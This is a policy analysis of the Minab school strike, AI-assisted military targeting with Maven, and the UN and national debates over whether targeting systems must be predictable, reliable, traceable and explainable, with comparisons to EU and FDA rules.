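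In findings published in September, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran attributed at least 178 civilian deaths to two American strikes on the same day, one in Minab and one in the town of Lamerd, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The mission said 22 people died in Lamerd, which leaves 156 for Minab and matches the prosecutor's count.

The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. According to Military Times, Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images found that the wall between the school and the compound was built between 2013 and 2016. *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) includes an image from December 2025 that shows people outside the walled-off school. The school also had its own website.

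Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the site was still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An American analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database planners used. Staff entered the site into the Maven Smart System, the targeting software made by Palantir, along with other possible targets. It became a recommended target for the first day, when American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

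The UN mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact and had no military use. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had acted recklessly and committed the war crime of an indiscriminate attack. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court requires. The US State Department said it gave the findings no credibility.

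The mission also said that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting a senior Iranian commander was at the site, while the officials' account centres on the old classification. Both could be true, but the first suggests a failure to check a recent report and the second a failure to maintain a file. Iran calls the attack deliberate, according to *Tehran accuses US of 'calculated' assault on school*. The target file and a record of what the approving officers saw could help to decide between these three accounts.

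### What officials say about AI in the strike

In May, Lyngaas reported for CNN in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that AI tools, including Anthropic's language model Claude, had sifted data to flag potential targets during the war. He added that it was not yet clear whether AI had contributed to the Minab error.

The officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times in September said that some staff had relied too much on the AI in Maven and had expected it to flag stale or inconsistent information. The newspaper couldn't establish why the staff expected this. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

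No published evidence shows that an AI model identified the school as a military site or gave it a score. The officials said the wrong classification was years old. The claim about excessive reliance carries some weight because it comes from people involved in the investigation. But they are anonymous and the Pentagon hasn't released their findings, so a causal role for AI remains unproven.

If the officials are right, the mistake was to assume that because there was no warning, someone or something had checked. A log that records only warnings would be empty in such a case, and an investigator couldn't tell from it whether the software had found no problem or had never checked. The log for the truck should therefore include every check the software ran. A person familiar with the matter told the Los Angeles Times that Palantir has since added a feature that rechecks the underlying intelligence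 for reasons to disqualify a target, and that it has caught some anomalies. This suggests that such a check was feasible, but it doesn't show that anyone had promised one in February.

A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that responsibility for any AI tool "rests with the human operator and the chain of command". Gary Corn, a former senior military lawyer, told him that investigators would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output. That is hard to answer for Minab because an analyst, the people who maintained the database, the planners, their commanders and a supplier each had some part in what happened, and several of them may have thought that checking the file was someone else's job. Matthias and Sparrow were concerned with unpredictable models, but the problem that the officials describe had little to do with that, since anyone who looked at a recent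 commercial satellite image could have seen the wall. A record of who last checked the file, and when, would help an investigator more than an explanation of how Maven's models work.

### The inspector general's findings

A Pentagon group that might have checked the site had nearly disappeared. In 2022 the department adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm, which included a centre for analysis and training. In May 2026 its inspector general reported on how it had carried out the plan. According to Military Times, the report found that staff had left the programme or been reassigned, that funding had ended for a platform to manage data on civilian harm, and that a senior steering committee had stopped meeting.

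Officials told the Los Angeles Times that several of the civilian-harm teams had together shrunk by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, and that the team at the command responsible for the strike had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. Such a review wasn't mandatory, and nobody knows whether it would have revealed the mistake. The loss of the data platform may do more damage over time, because investigators will struggle to find recurring errors if they can't compare records from many strikes.

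Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA told the September hearing that the military has limited ability to determine whether AI contributes to the wrongful targeting of civilians. She proposed that the Pentagon's annual reports to Congress on civilian casualties state whether AI was involved. The proposal needs a precise definition of involvement, because if nearly every target passes through Maven, the answer will nearly always be yes and readers will learn little. The reports would be more useful if they stated which steps the software performed and at which step the error arose.

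### What to publish and what to withhold

The Pentagon began its full investigation of the Minab school strike in March, and officials say it has been nearly complete for several months. In October, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg article in The Straits Times, reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to withhold the report until after the congressional elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said the investigation was still under way. On 22 November, after the elections, *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian page on 72news.ru relaying an article in *The Atlantic*, still described the causes of the strike as undisclosed.

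Armed forces have some good reasons for secrecy besides the risk of showing an enemy what to disguise. *Through a Glass, Darkly* warns that openness about how a system works may help attackers poison its data by planting false examples for it to learn from. A log may also refer to an intercepted call or an informant, and publishing either could end the source's usefulness or get someone killed. Suppliers want to keep their models from competitors, but this reason is the weakest after a death, because an investigator can query a model without publishing it, and a military can require that access in the contract.

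The harm from disclosure varies a great deal between the records in the log. If the model recognises launchers by the rear axle, the force has a strong case for withholding that fact, at least until engineers replace the model. It has a much weaker case for withholding how long the officer looked, who approved the strike or when somebody last checked the file. At Minab, anyone can see the wall on satellite images, so confirming that planners missed it would do little to help an enemy deceive a sensor. Silence also hurts the United States, which says it doesn't target civilians but has published no records to rebut Iran's claim that it did.

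Some facts must stay secret, but an independent body could examine them in private. *Through a Glass, Darkly* doubts that militaries will allow extensive outside audits of their AI systems. They are unlikely to do so voluntarily, but a legislature could require it. The reviewers would need security clearances, the power to demand logs and query the model, and independence from the chain of command that approved the strike. They would also need the authority to decide what to publish, after hearing the military's objections.

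An Army inquiry into American deaths in the same war shows the problem with letting a military investigate itself. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* describes an unpublished, heavily redacted report of nearly 400 pages on an attack that killed six US soldiers in Kuwait on 1 March. Army investigators concluded that their colleagues had made every effort to prevent loss of life. Some families were dissatisfied after private briefings. A major who survived the attack told Congress that leaders had ignored warnings, and he wants an independent investigation. With the report unpublished, the families have no good way to check whether the Army's conclusion is correct.

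The UN mission was independent of the Pentagon, but Shalev reports that it wrote to Washington three times and got no reply, so it had to assess American decisions without American records. The Pentagon's inspector general has better access and published criticism of the civilian-harm programme, but the president can dismiss inspectors general and dismissed the Pentagon's in January 2025.

Congress could also act as a check. A draft defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give a committee the final Minab report within 30 days of completing it. Since the Pentagon decides when the report is complete, it could delay the deadline by leaving the last details unfinished. A deadline that ran from the date of the strike, with extensions only if the independent reviewers agreed, would be harder to avoid.

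The farmer's family doesn't need to know about the axle, but a closed review could still tell them whether the officer meant to hit that truck, what the officer believed it was carrying, which check failed or never took place, and who was responsible for that check.

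## International law and the dispute over four words

No treaty on the conduct of war expressly requires a targeting system to keep a log, or anyone to be able to explain its outputs. Some governments and lawyers think existing rules already require much of this indirectly. Others disagree, and in September 2026 the two sides argued at the United Nations over four words: predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

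### Reviewing a new weapon

The duty to review new weapons comes from article 36 of Additional Protocol I, and the British campaign organisation Article 36 is named after it. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether its use would break international law in some or all circumstances. Government lawyers usually check first whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as with chemical and biological weapons. They then ask whether it would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether forces can aim it at a specific military target and limit its effects. They consider normal or expected use, since nobody could review every possible misuse.

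The lawyers might approve an autonomous version of the truck software for open desert in daylight and forbid it near villages or at dusk. To decide, they need test results for each of those conditions. They don't need a heat map for every label, and article 36 doesn't require one. But if the testers never tried the software on loads under tarpaulins, the lawyers have to request more tests or find other evidence of what the model relies on.

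The protocol doesn't set out a procedure for these reviews, and states don't have to publish them. The United States, Israel, India, Pakistan and Turkey aren't parties to it. Ukraine's delegate pointed out during the UN talks that some states outside the protocol have effective reviews, while some parties have none. Lawyers disagree about whether article 36 covers software that only advises an officer. Such software isn't itself a weapon, so a state could argue that it needs no review, even though its mistakes can kill people.

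States also disagree about which updates require a review. One UN draft asked states to review any modification with a "substantial impact" on how a weapon selects and attacks targets. New Zealand objected that a state may need a review to find out whether the impact is substantial. The United States wanted to delete the clause or limit it to changes that could make a weapon unlawful or substantially alter the circumstances in which forces may lawfully use it. If a retrained version of the truck software began to mistake tractors for launchers in snow, the American wording would require a review only if someone had noticed the mistake.

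### Whether opacity can make a weapon unlawful

The legal case against opaque models starts from the rules on attack. Proportionality requires a commander to estimate civilian harm before attacking, and the protocol prohibits attacks with weapons whose effects can't be limited as it requires. Both rules assume that someone can foresee roughly what the weapon will do. If nobody knows what a model relies on, the argument goes, nobody can foresee how it will behave in conditions that differ from its tests. A commander who activates it in those conditions therefore can't make the judgement the law requires.

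Switzerland's delegate asked how a state could comply with the law without being able to predict the effects of its systems. Utrecht University's delegate, speaking also for the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security, accepted that no treaty lists predictability as a separate requirement, but called it an "implicit operational necessity" because the duties of precaution and proportionality depend on people being able to foresee the effects of an attack.

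The usual reply is that the law regulates what weapons do, whatever mechanism they use. A gunner has to know where shells land and how widely they scatter, but not the chemistry of the propellant. The American delegate said that the law of armed conflict contains no abstract requirement to understand a weapon. Israel's delegate argued that the law requires reasonable efforts to assess the expected harm, using information reasonably available before the attack, but doesn't separately require that people be able to anticipate the weapon's effects. The delegate said nobody could meet such a requirement, because unexpected things happen often in battle.

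The reply is right that no rule requires an explanation for its own sake. Suppose two models each mislabel one ordinary truck in 10,000 in a large, realistic test, but engineers can interpret only one of them. If a commander uses both only in the tested conditions, there is no obvious legal reason to treat them differently.

The comparison with shells is weaker in untested conditions. A gunner can use physics to calculate how cold air will change a shell's range, but there is no similar way to work out from summer tests how snow will change a neural network's labels. If an explanation shows that the model relies on dirt roads, it may be the best evidence available of what will happen when snow covers them. The duty to do everything feasible to verify a target could then require the force to look for that evidence. Israel's standard of reasonable effort could lead to the same result, because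 a commander who knows nothing about how a weapon performs in snow, but could easily find out, hasn't made a reasonable effort.

On this reading, existing law requires a system to be predictable enough for a force to judge an attack beforehand. It requires an explanation only when the force has no other feasible way to make that judgement.

### How the words entered the draft

The UN talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and incendiary devices. In 2023 its parties told a group of governmental experts to agree by consensus on elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), the group's Dutch chair then developed a "rolling text" and revised it as the talks went on.

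The 18 December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* contains none of the four words but addresses some of the same issues. It would prohibit the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. Under the text, states should ensure, through testing and training, that people understand the weapon's capabilities, limitations and likely effects, and displays should be understandable.

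The chair had put the words back into the text by the time the group's last session opened on 31 August 2026, and several delegates welcomed this. Under the new clause, states should ensure that autonomous weapons identify, select and engage targets in a predictable and reliable manner, and that the weapons' functioning and effects are predictable, explainable and traceable. Norway's delegate stressed that "should" made this a recommendation.

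The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records the debate on the clause in unofficial transcripts produced by speech-recognition software. Pakistan gave the fullest defence of the words. Another paragraph required people to decide, from a weapon's anticipated effects, whether its use would be lawful. Pakistan's delegate said they could do this only if the system was predictable, meaning that they could anticipate its behaviour, and that the decision would be meaningful only if the system was reliable, meaning that it consistently behaved as anticipated. Later paragraphs required individual accountability and effective investigation, which Pakistan considered impossible without traceability and explainability. The International Committee of the Red Cross called all four words "bridging concepts" between the technology and compliance with the law.

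### Objections to the words

Russia's delegate said it was still unclear what the words meant and how to apply them. Russia offered to help define them but had trouble accepting a text that only mentioned them. India was willing to work on "predictable" and "reliable", but had reservations about "explainable" and "traceable" because states had no common interpretation of them and couldn't tell what they would mean for weapon design.

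Nottingham University's delegate proposed definitions of all four words the next day. The definitions of reliability and predictability were close to the usual technical ones. The delegate defined traceability as recording, keeping and reconstructing a system's inputs, outputs and behaviour. Explainability was defined as understanding these, and the system's performance, in foreseeable conditions.

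These definitions answer much of Russia's objection, and the one for traceability could be used in a contract as written. The definition of explainability is less useful because it doesn't specify who must understand the system or how well. It could mean an engineer with a month to study the model or an officer with two minutes. Norway argued that the group was only proposing elements for others to develop, so it didn't need exhaustive definitions yet.

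Other delegations worried that the words set an impossible standard. The chair had removed "adequate" from the clause because some states found it ambiguous. Turkey wanted it back, arguing that absolute predictability isn't realistic for learning systems. France said that complete explainability may not always be possible or necessary. Australia and Singapore supported adding "adequately" or "sufficiently", according to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon's meeting.

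Australia also explained that such a word should mean predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and keep the system's use lawful. This is better than "adequately" alone, because a reviewer can ask which judgement a person has to make and whether the available information supports it. Pakistan later said it wasn't seeking absolute predictability and was open to a qualifier, so this disagreement looked fairly easy to settle.

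The United Kingdom wanted to drop "traceable" and have "explainable" cover it. Its delegate said engineers use "traceable" to mean that a system's history, its data and the logic behind an output can be reconstructed, not that a weapon can be traced back to the person responsible. She considered the engineers' meaning closely related to explainability. She didn't object to the idea but thought "explainable" alone would be clearer.

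That change would have been a loss, because a good explanation of a label doesn't show an investigator who approved the strike or, as in the Minab case, when someone last checked the target file.

China proposed deleting "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" because it wanted to leave states room for their own regulation and military circumstances. The United States had a narrower objection and would accept some of the terms if the text tied them to rules such as distinction and proportionality. It proposed instead that states ensure, "as appropriate", that people could understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations and use it lawfully. States would do this by testing the weapon's reliability. This wording kept reliability but did not mention explaining an output or reconstructing a decision.

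The American wording would give testers a clear purpose, but tests before a strike don't help anyone investigate it afterwards. As a compromise, Utrecht University suggested dropping the clause if necessary and putting its substance elsewhere. Utrecht's delegate said that other paragraphs of the draft already covered predictability, reliability and explainability, but that the draft barely covered traceability. Utrecht therefore proposed adding a sentence to the paragraph on investigations, asking states to keep records such as operational logs. A duty to keep logs is easier to define than a duty to be traceable, and it would have met much of India's concern about what the word required in practice.

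### From the draft to the final report

A third United Nations transcript covers the delegates' discussion of a revised draft, which the chair circulated on 3 September. Chile, Pakistan, Austria and Peru regretted that the draft no longer contained "explainable". The United States now preferred to delete the whole clause, saying that the concepts needed much more work. Israel agreed and objected especially to "traceable". Pakistan replied that it couldn't see how states would ensure accountability without traceability. With a day left, the chair postponed the question.

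The group adopted its report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September. According to Human Rights Watch, the final version doesn't refer to any of the four concepts.

| Word | December 2025 draft | Start of final session | Revised draft, 3 September | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reliable | No | Yes | Yes, as "adequately reliable" | No |
| Traceable | No | Yes | Yes | No |
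| Explainable | No | Yes | No | No |

Human Rights Watch says that Russia and the United States were among the states that weakened the text, but doesn't say who insisted on this cut. Under the consensus rule, a few delegations could block wording that most others wanted. The final report also lost its references to ethical considerations and to the design and development of weapons.

The chair presented the report to treaty parties the following week, as transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said its risk-reduction measures rest on a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances "can be understood". If his summary follows the text closely, that wording is slightly weaker than the December draft, which asked states to ensure that capabilities and effects "are understood". The difference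 matters because a weapon's designer may be able to understand it even if the commander who activates it does not.

The paragraph that Utrecht wanted to add logs to also weakened during the talks. In December it included a call for effective internal mechanisms for "investigation, reporting and appropriate action" after incidents. By 3 September those words were gone, and the British delegate remarked that the sentence seemed to lack an object.

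Losing the four words has little immediate legal effect, because the clause on them was only a recommendation in a non-binding report. The political effect may be larger, because later negotiators will now have to win agreement to restore the words. Ireland had wanted to keep them so that those negotiators could carry them forward.

The December text covers only autonomous weapons, so even the fullest draft wouldn't have covered a system that labels a truck on the officer's screen and waits for approval. Lavender and Maven would also fall outside the text if they work as their militaries say.

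### The November mandate and the Red Cross's proposal

Supporters of a treaty hoped that the convention's review conference in November would open formal negotiations. Automated Decision Research had counted 76 states in favour of negotiating on the basis of the group's text, including 70 that were parties to the convention, a majority of the convention's parties. But those states had endorsed versions under discussion between May 2025 and the start of the last session, so their support doesn't show that they were satisfied with the final report, or that all of them wanted the four words, which the December draft had omitted.

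The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews reports that states instead gave a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument and to recommend what legal force it should have, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument remained possible. The UN Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026.

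Agreement by 2028 will be difficult because the convention's parties work by consensus, so a large majority can't override the states that object. In September, Russia said it saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions or prohibitions on these weapons. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee, which can pass resolutions by majority, had backed a call for negotiations.

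The Red Cross regretted the outcome and repeated its call for a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. Since 2021 it has held that states should prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Such a ban would make explainability part of a legal test, which is more than the deleted clause would have done.

The ban would need to specify what has to be predictable. Software that mislabels one ordinary truck in 20 has a predictable error rate, even though nobody can say which trucks it will mislabel. The rules against indiscriminate attacks are a better reason to reject such a system than a ban on unpredictability. The ban would do more against a weapon that had excellent test results in summer but had never been tested in snow, because nobody could say how often it would fail in snow. It would therefore work best if it applied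 to the use of a weapon in particular conditions as well as to whole types of weapon.

In a working paper for the last session, the ICRC (2026) also proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly, and a rule limiting other autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature. A missile launcher meets that description, but a civilian truck carrying soldiers doesn't. Under this rule, the software wouldn't have to judge how people are using an object, which a camera often can't show. But the rule wouldn't protect a farmer whose pipes look like launch tubes, so the ICRC also needs the ban on unpredictable weapons.

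### Declarations that use the words

Governments have accepted similar language more readily in non-binding texts. In 2021 the NATO allies, including the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Turkey, agreed on six principles for the responsible use of artificial intelligence. Two of these are headed "Explainability and Traceability" and "Reliability". Under the first, applications should be appropriately understandable and transparent, partly through review procedures.

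A government can adopt a principle as policy and, without contradicting itself, oppose including the same term in a text that lawyers may later cite as evidence of a legal duty. But the NATO principles make it harder for NATO members to claim that the words are too vague to use. The British delegate acknowledged in Geneva that the words were widely used technical terms, although they had no distinct legal meaning.

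The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. It calls for methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation to be transparent to relevant defence personnel and auditable by them. It also calls on states to train users to understand a system's limits, and to test the system for well-defined uses. The transparency provision is more practical than the single word "explainable" because it specifies what should be disclosed and to whom. But it covers only defence personnel, so it gives no access to an outside investigator or the farmer's family.

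The wording closest to the officer's needs comes from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023. The Blueprint for Action from the 2024 summit in Seoul says that relevant personnel should be able to adequately understand, explain, trace and trust a system's outputs. About 60 states supported it, but China did not. Support fell at the next summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration. The United States and China did not sign.

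These declarations cover military uses of artificial intelligence in general, so unlike the UN text, they apply to software that advises an officer. None of them specifies how much understanding is adequate for a decision made in two minutes, or provides for anyone to check. Their effect depends on what each government puts into its own orders and contracts.

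## National rules and suppliers' conditions

The United States has published a lot about how its forces should buy, test and approve AI. The older documents call for systems that people understand, while the newest call mainly for systems that work and that no supplier can switch off.

### American rules before 2026

In February 2020, the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI. Under the "Traceable" principle, relevant personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology and how engineers develop and operate it. Methods and documentation should also be transparent and auditable, as the 2023 political declaration later called for. This is narrower than what an investigator means by traceability, since a supplier could document the truck software's design thoroughly while the armed force kept no record of what the officer's screen showed. The principles set no penalty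 for failing to follow them.

A separate order, Directive 3000.09, covers autonomy in weapons. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The Pentagon revised it in January 2023. Breaking Defense reported that the text grew from 15 to 24 pages, adding a flowchart for officials and a new working group but no major new limits. Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the nine-country study of automation bias, led the Pentagon office responsible for the revision. He told reporters that the revision was "not a major policy change" and prohibited no particular weapon, Breaking Defense also reported.

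The 2023 directive comes close to imposing a duty to explain. It says the technologies and data sources in these weapons should be transparent to, auditable by and explainable by relevant personnel. The display must be easy for trained operators to understand, and testers must show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must also allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase the directive doesn't define. The directive sets no maximum error rate and doesn't require a calibrated confidence score. "Relevant personnel" could mean a few engineers in a test office, so the officer with two minutes to decide might get no explanation at all.

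Some autonomous weapons must also pass two senior reviews. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon before formal development. The same officials must approve it again before forces receive it, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The deputy defence secretary can waive these reviews, but not the legal review, when the military need is urgent. Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior reviews, including supervised guns that defend ships and bases against sudden attack.

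The rules that apply to the truck software depend on what it is connected to. If the drone chooses and attacks trucks by itself, it needs both senior reviews. If it attacks only a truck that the officer has selected, the directive treats it as semi-autonomous, so the testing and display rules apply but the senior reviews don't. If the software ranks trucks on a separate screen and isn't part of a weapon, the directive doesn't apply. Like MIL-STD-882E, the directive requires less when an officer is expected to catch the software's mistakes.

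The sanction is that senior officials can refuse approval. It may have had some effect, because Lawfare reported that some Pentagon leaders had read the earlier version as a de facto barrier to developing autonomous systems. But outsiders can't tell how strictly reviewers apply the directive, or whether they have ever rejected a weapon because its workings couldn't be explained. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Defense Department spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still described the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive.

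### New orders in 2026

Under the AI strategy that Hegseth issued in January, the department accepts that moving too slowly is riskier than using imperfectly aligned models, meaning models that don't reliably do what people intend. Officials may waive requirements that no statute imposes, and the strategy lists testing and certification among the areas where they should remove obstacles. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that Hegseth also ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models.

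In April the Pentagon approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine but did not publish it. Bloomberg News obtained the document, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report. The doctrine describes humans initiating actions in current practice and foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". At present, an officer who can't decide within two minutes whether to strike a truck spares it. If AI initiates strikes, the same hesitation could let the strike go ahead.

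The doctrine also warns against over-reliance on AI and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but doesn't supply them. It suggests that AI could corroborate target data by comparing it across several platforms. As with the truck's two sensors, that would help only if the platforms' errors were independent. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions.

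President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It requires military and intelligence AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The definition of "robust" is demanding because it includes maintaining performance outside the conditions the system was intended for. Taken literally, that would cover snow, netting and a truck under a tarpaulin. "Controllable" means that people can monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct it when necessary. An officer could monitor and correct the software without knowing why it had labelled the truck a launcher. The memorandum doesn't mention transparency or explanation.

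The memorandum's section on accountability concerns censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and Americans' civil liberties. Commanders remain accountable for meeting those obligations, but the section doesn't mention people killed by mistake in a strike. The memorandum also states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court.

The memorandum requires agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, with exceptions of up to a year. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring interprets this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The wording is broader than that, so an agency could also use it against a supplier whose models kept failing tests.

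The memorandum replaced President Biden's 2024 memorandum on the same subject, along with the guidance issued under it. That guidance had prohibited forces from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless the AI was rigorously tested and overseen by trained people. This was one of the few American rules that dealt directly with software that only advises. The new memorandum requires a replacement policy, standard testing methods and a classified annex, so there may be safeguards that the public can't read.

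### The overdue update to the directive

The memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon had announced no update by early December, so the 2023 version remains the latest public text. The update may be late, or it may be finished but unpublished, like the targeting doctrine.

The memorandum doesn't order the Pentagon to remove the wording on explanation, so the update could keep it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that the directive must now also undergo a yearly review, tied to advances in AI. Frequent reviews could help the rules keep up with the technology, but wording that changed every year would be harder for testers and suppliers to follow.

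Senator Ruben Gallego questioned the short deadline, and his letter (Gallego, 2026) asked how the update would prevent friendly fire involving autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons and targeting recommendations. Covering recommendations would close a gap, because the present directive leaves out purely advisory software. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that he had received no reply about a week later. Horowitz was less worried about the update and told NOTUS that he trusted the military to prioritise reliability. But a military has stronger reasons to want a weapon that hits real launchers than to find out how often it hits farmers in places that investigators can't reach.

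The Pentagon is changing how it tests and approves these weapons. In September, Hegseth created an office called Project Agincourt to prepare a new command for autonomous warfare. The office will try out a purchasing process that stresses rapid testing and fielding, according to the National Law Review. Its leaders wrote in October that the military would use competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which systems to buy in quantity, as MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports. Combat can show whether a drone survives jamming, but to judge whether it chose the right targets, someone still has to establish afterwards what was in each truck it hit.

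Under a September memo on defences against drones, anyone who rejects a request to use such a defence must sign a written explanation, ExecutiveGov reports. Lawyers should finish reviewing a weapon within ten days of receiving the necessary information, and approvers are to grant interim permission when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable. Many of these weapons attack unmanned aircraft, so a mistake is less likely to kill than a mistaken strike on a truck. If the Pentagon extended the approach to other weapons, officials would have to justify a refusal in writing, but the software would not have to provide an explanation for classifying a target as a missile launcher.

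Congress may impose stricter requirements. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require the systems it covers to record the data and logic used to select targets, and the Pentagon to keep a repository of failures and near misses. Liang writes that the bill would also make the directive's reviews law, so a defence secretary could no longer abolish them alone. He calls its passage through Congress uncertain. The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon.

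### Britain and China

The British rule covers more systems than the American directive. Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), which the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024, applies to AI throughout British defence, including software that only advises. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, JSP 936's standard for human control is "appropriate human oversight".

JSP 936 puts into practice the 2022 policy *Ambitious, safe, responsible*. Under that policy, relevant individuals must appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and designers must include ways to make this possible. The ministry concedes that some learned systems are hard to explain fully. In those cases, it must be able to audit either the system or its outputs well enough to satisfy the people formally responsible.

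This suits image software because testers can check thousands of its labels, though only in the conditions they test. But the people who judge the audit work for the ministry that wants the system. JSP 936 requires each defence organisation to appoint a senior officer for responsible AI, and requires higher-level approval for riskier projects. Withholding that approval is the main sanction. The policy gives people harmed by a strike no right to an explanation.

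China publishes less about its forces' internal rules. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, it urged states to make the technology safer, more reliable and more controllable and to keep weapons under human control, a position similar to the American memorandum's. In 2022 it described unacceptable autonomous weapons as those that are lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to evolve by themselves. A weapon that a person can stop doesn't fit this description, however opaque it is. These papers state a diplomatic position and impose no penalties on Chinese officers or suppliers.

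China's civil law on personal information, which took effect in 2021, lets people ask for an explanation of an automated decision that has a major effect on their rights and interests.

### What civil law requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes similar but much more detailed duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that selects job applicants or helps decide who receives public benefits. The systems must log events automatically. Suppliers must declare accuracy levels, describe conditions that could affect performance and make the system transparent enough for users to interpret its output. They must also design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, watch for automation bias and override it. The Act doesn't require a calibrated score for each output, so a system with a declared accuracy of 95 per cent could still display misleading confidence scores.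 Companies that breach the main duties face fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when someone uses one of the listed systems to make a decision that seriously affects them. They can ask whoever made the decision, who must describe the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The explanation does not have to include a faithful account of the model's reasoning. For example, an employer could truthfully tell an applicant that a low score led to their rejection without knowing what had lowered the score.

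None of this applies to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a police force used a targeting program to sort suspects, it could fall within the Act, because the exclusion depends on use rather than design.

American medical law offers a comparison for decision support in targeting. Software that advises a doctor can be exempt from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, the doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendation. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images. In guidance issued in 2022 and revised in 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treated urgency as a reason for more regulation, because a doctor making an urgent decision may not have time for that review. The truck software analyses images and gives the officer two minutes, so its medical equivalent would fail both conditions.

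Suppliers of regulated devices don't have to explain every output either. They must satisfy the FDA that the device is safe and effective, though most do so by showing that it is comparable to one already on sale. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommends that makers of AI devices report performance with confidence intervals and for different groups of patients. The guidance isn't binding, but the FDA can keep a device off the market. A manufacturer that learns its device may have contributed to a death generally has 30 days to report this to the FDA.

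The table compares who can demand an account in each setting.

| Use of the software | Who can demand an account | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting a job applicant in the EU, once the duties apply | The applicant and public authorities | Fines and other national penalties |
| Reading medical scans in the US | The FDA | Removal from the market |
| Selecting and attacking trucks from a US drone | Senior Pentagon officials, before development and before use | Refusal of approval |
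| Advising a US officer which truck to attack | The military as user and buyer | Loss of the contract |

Weapons are the use of AI most likely to kill, yet they can carry the weakest legal duty to explain. The gap lies mainly in enforcement, since on paper the American directive on weapons calls for explainable technology, while the FDA's rules don't require it for every medical device. But the department that wants the weapon also enforces the directive, whereas the FDA is separate from the companies that sell the devices it regulates.

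### Governments' reasons for the difference

The EU's AI Act exempts military systems partly because the EU's treaties leave national security to member states. The Act's preamble adds that international law is the more appropriate framework for AI used with lethal force. That reason would be stronger if international law contained equivalent duties to keep logs, declare accuracy and explain decisions.

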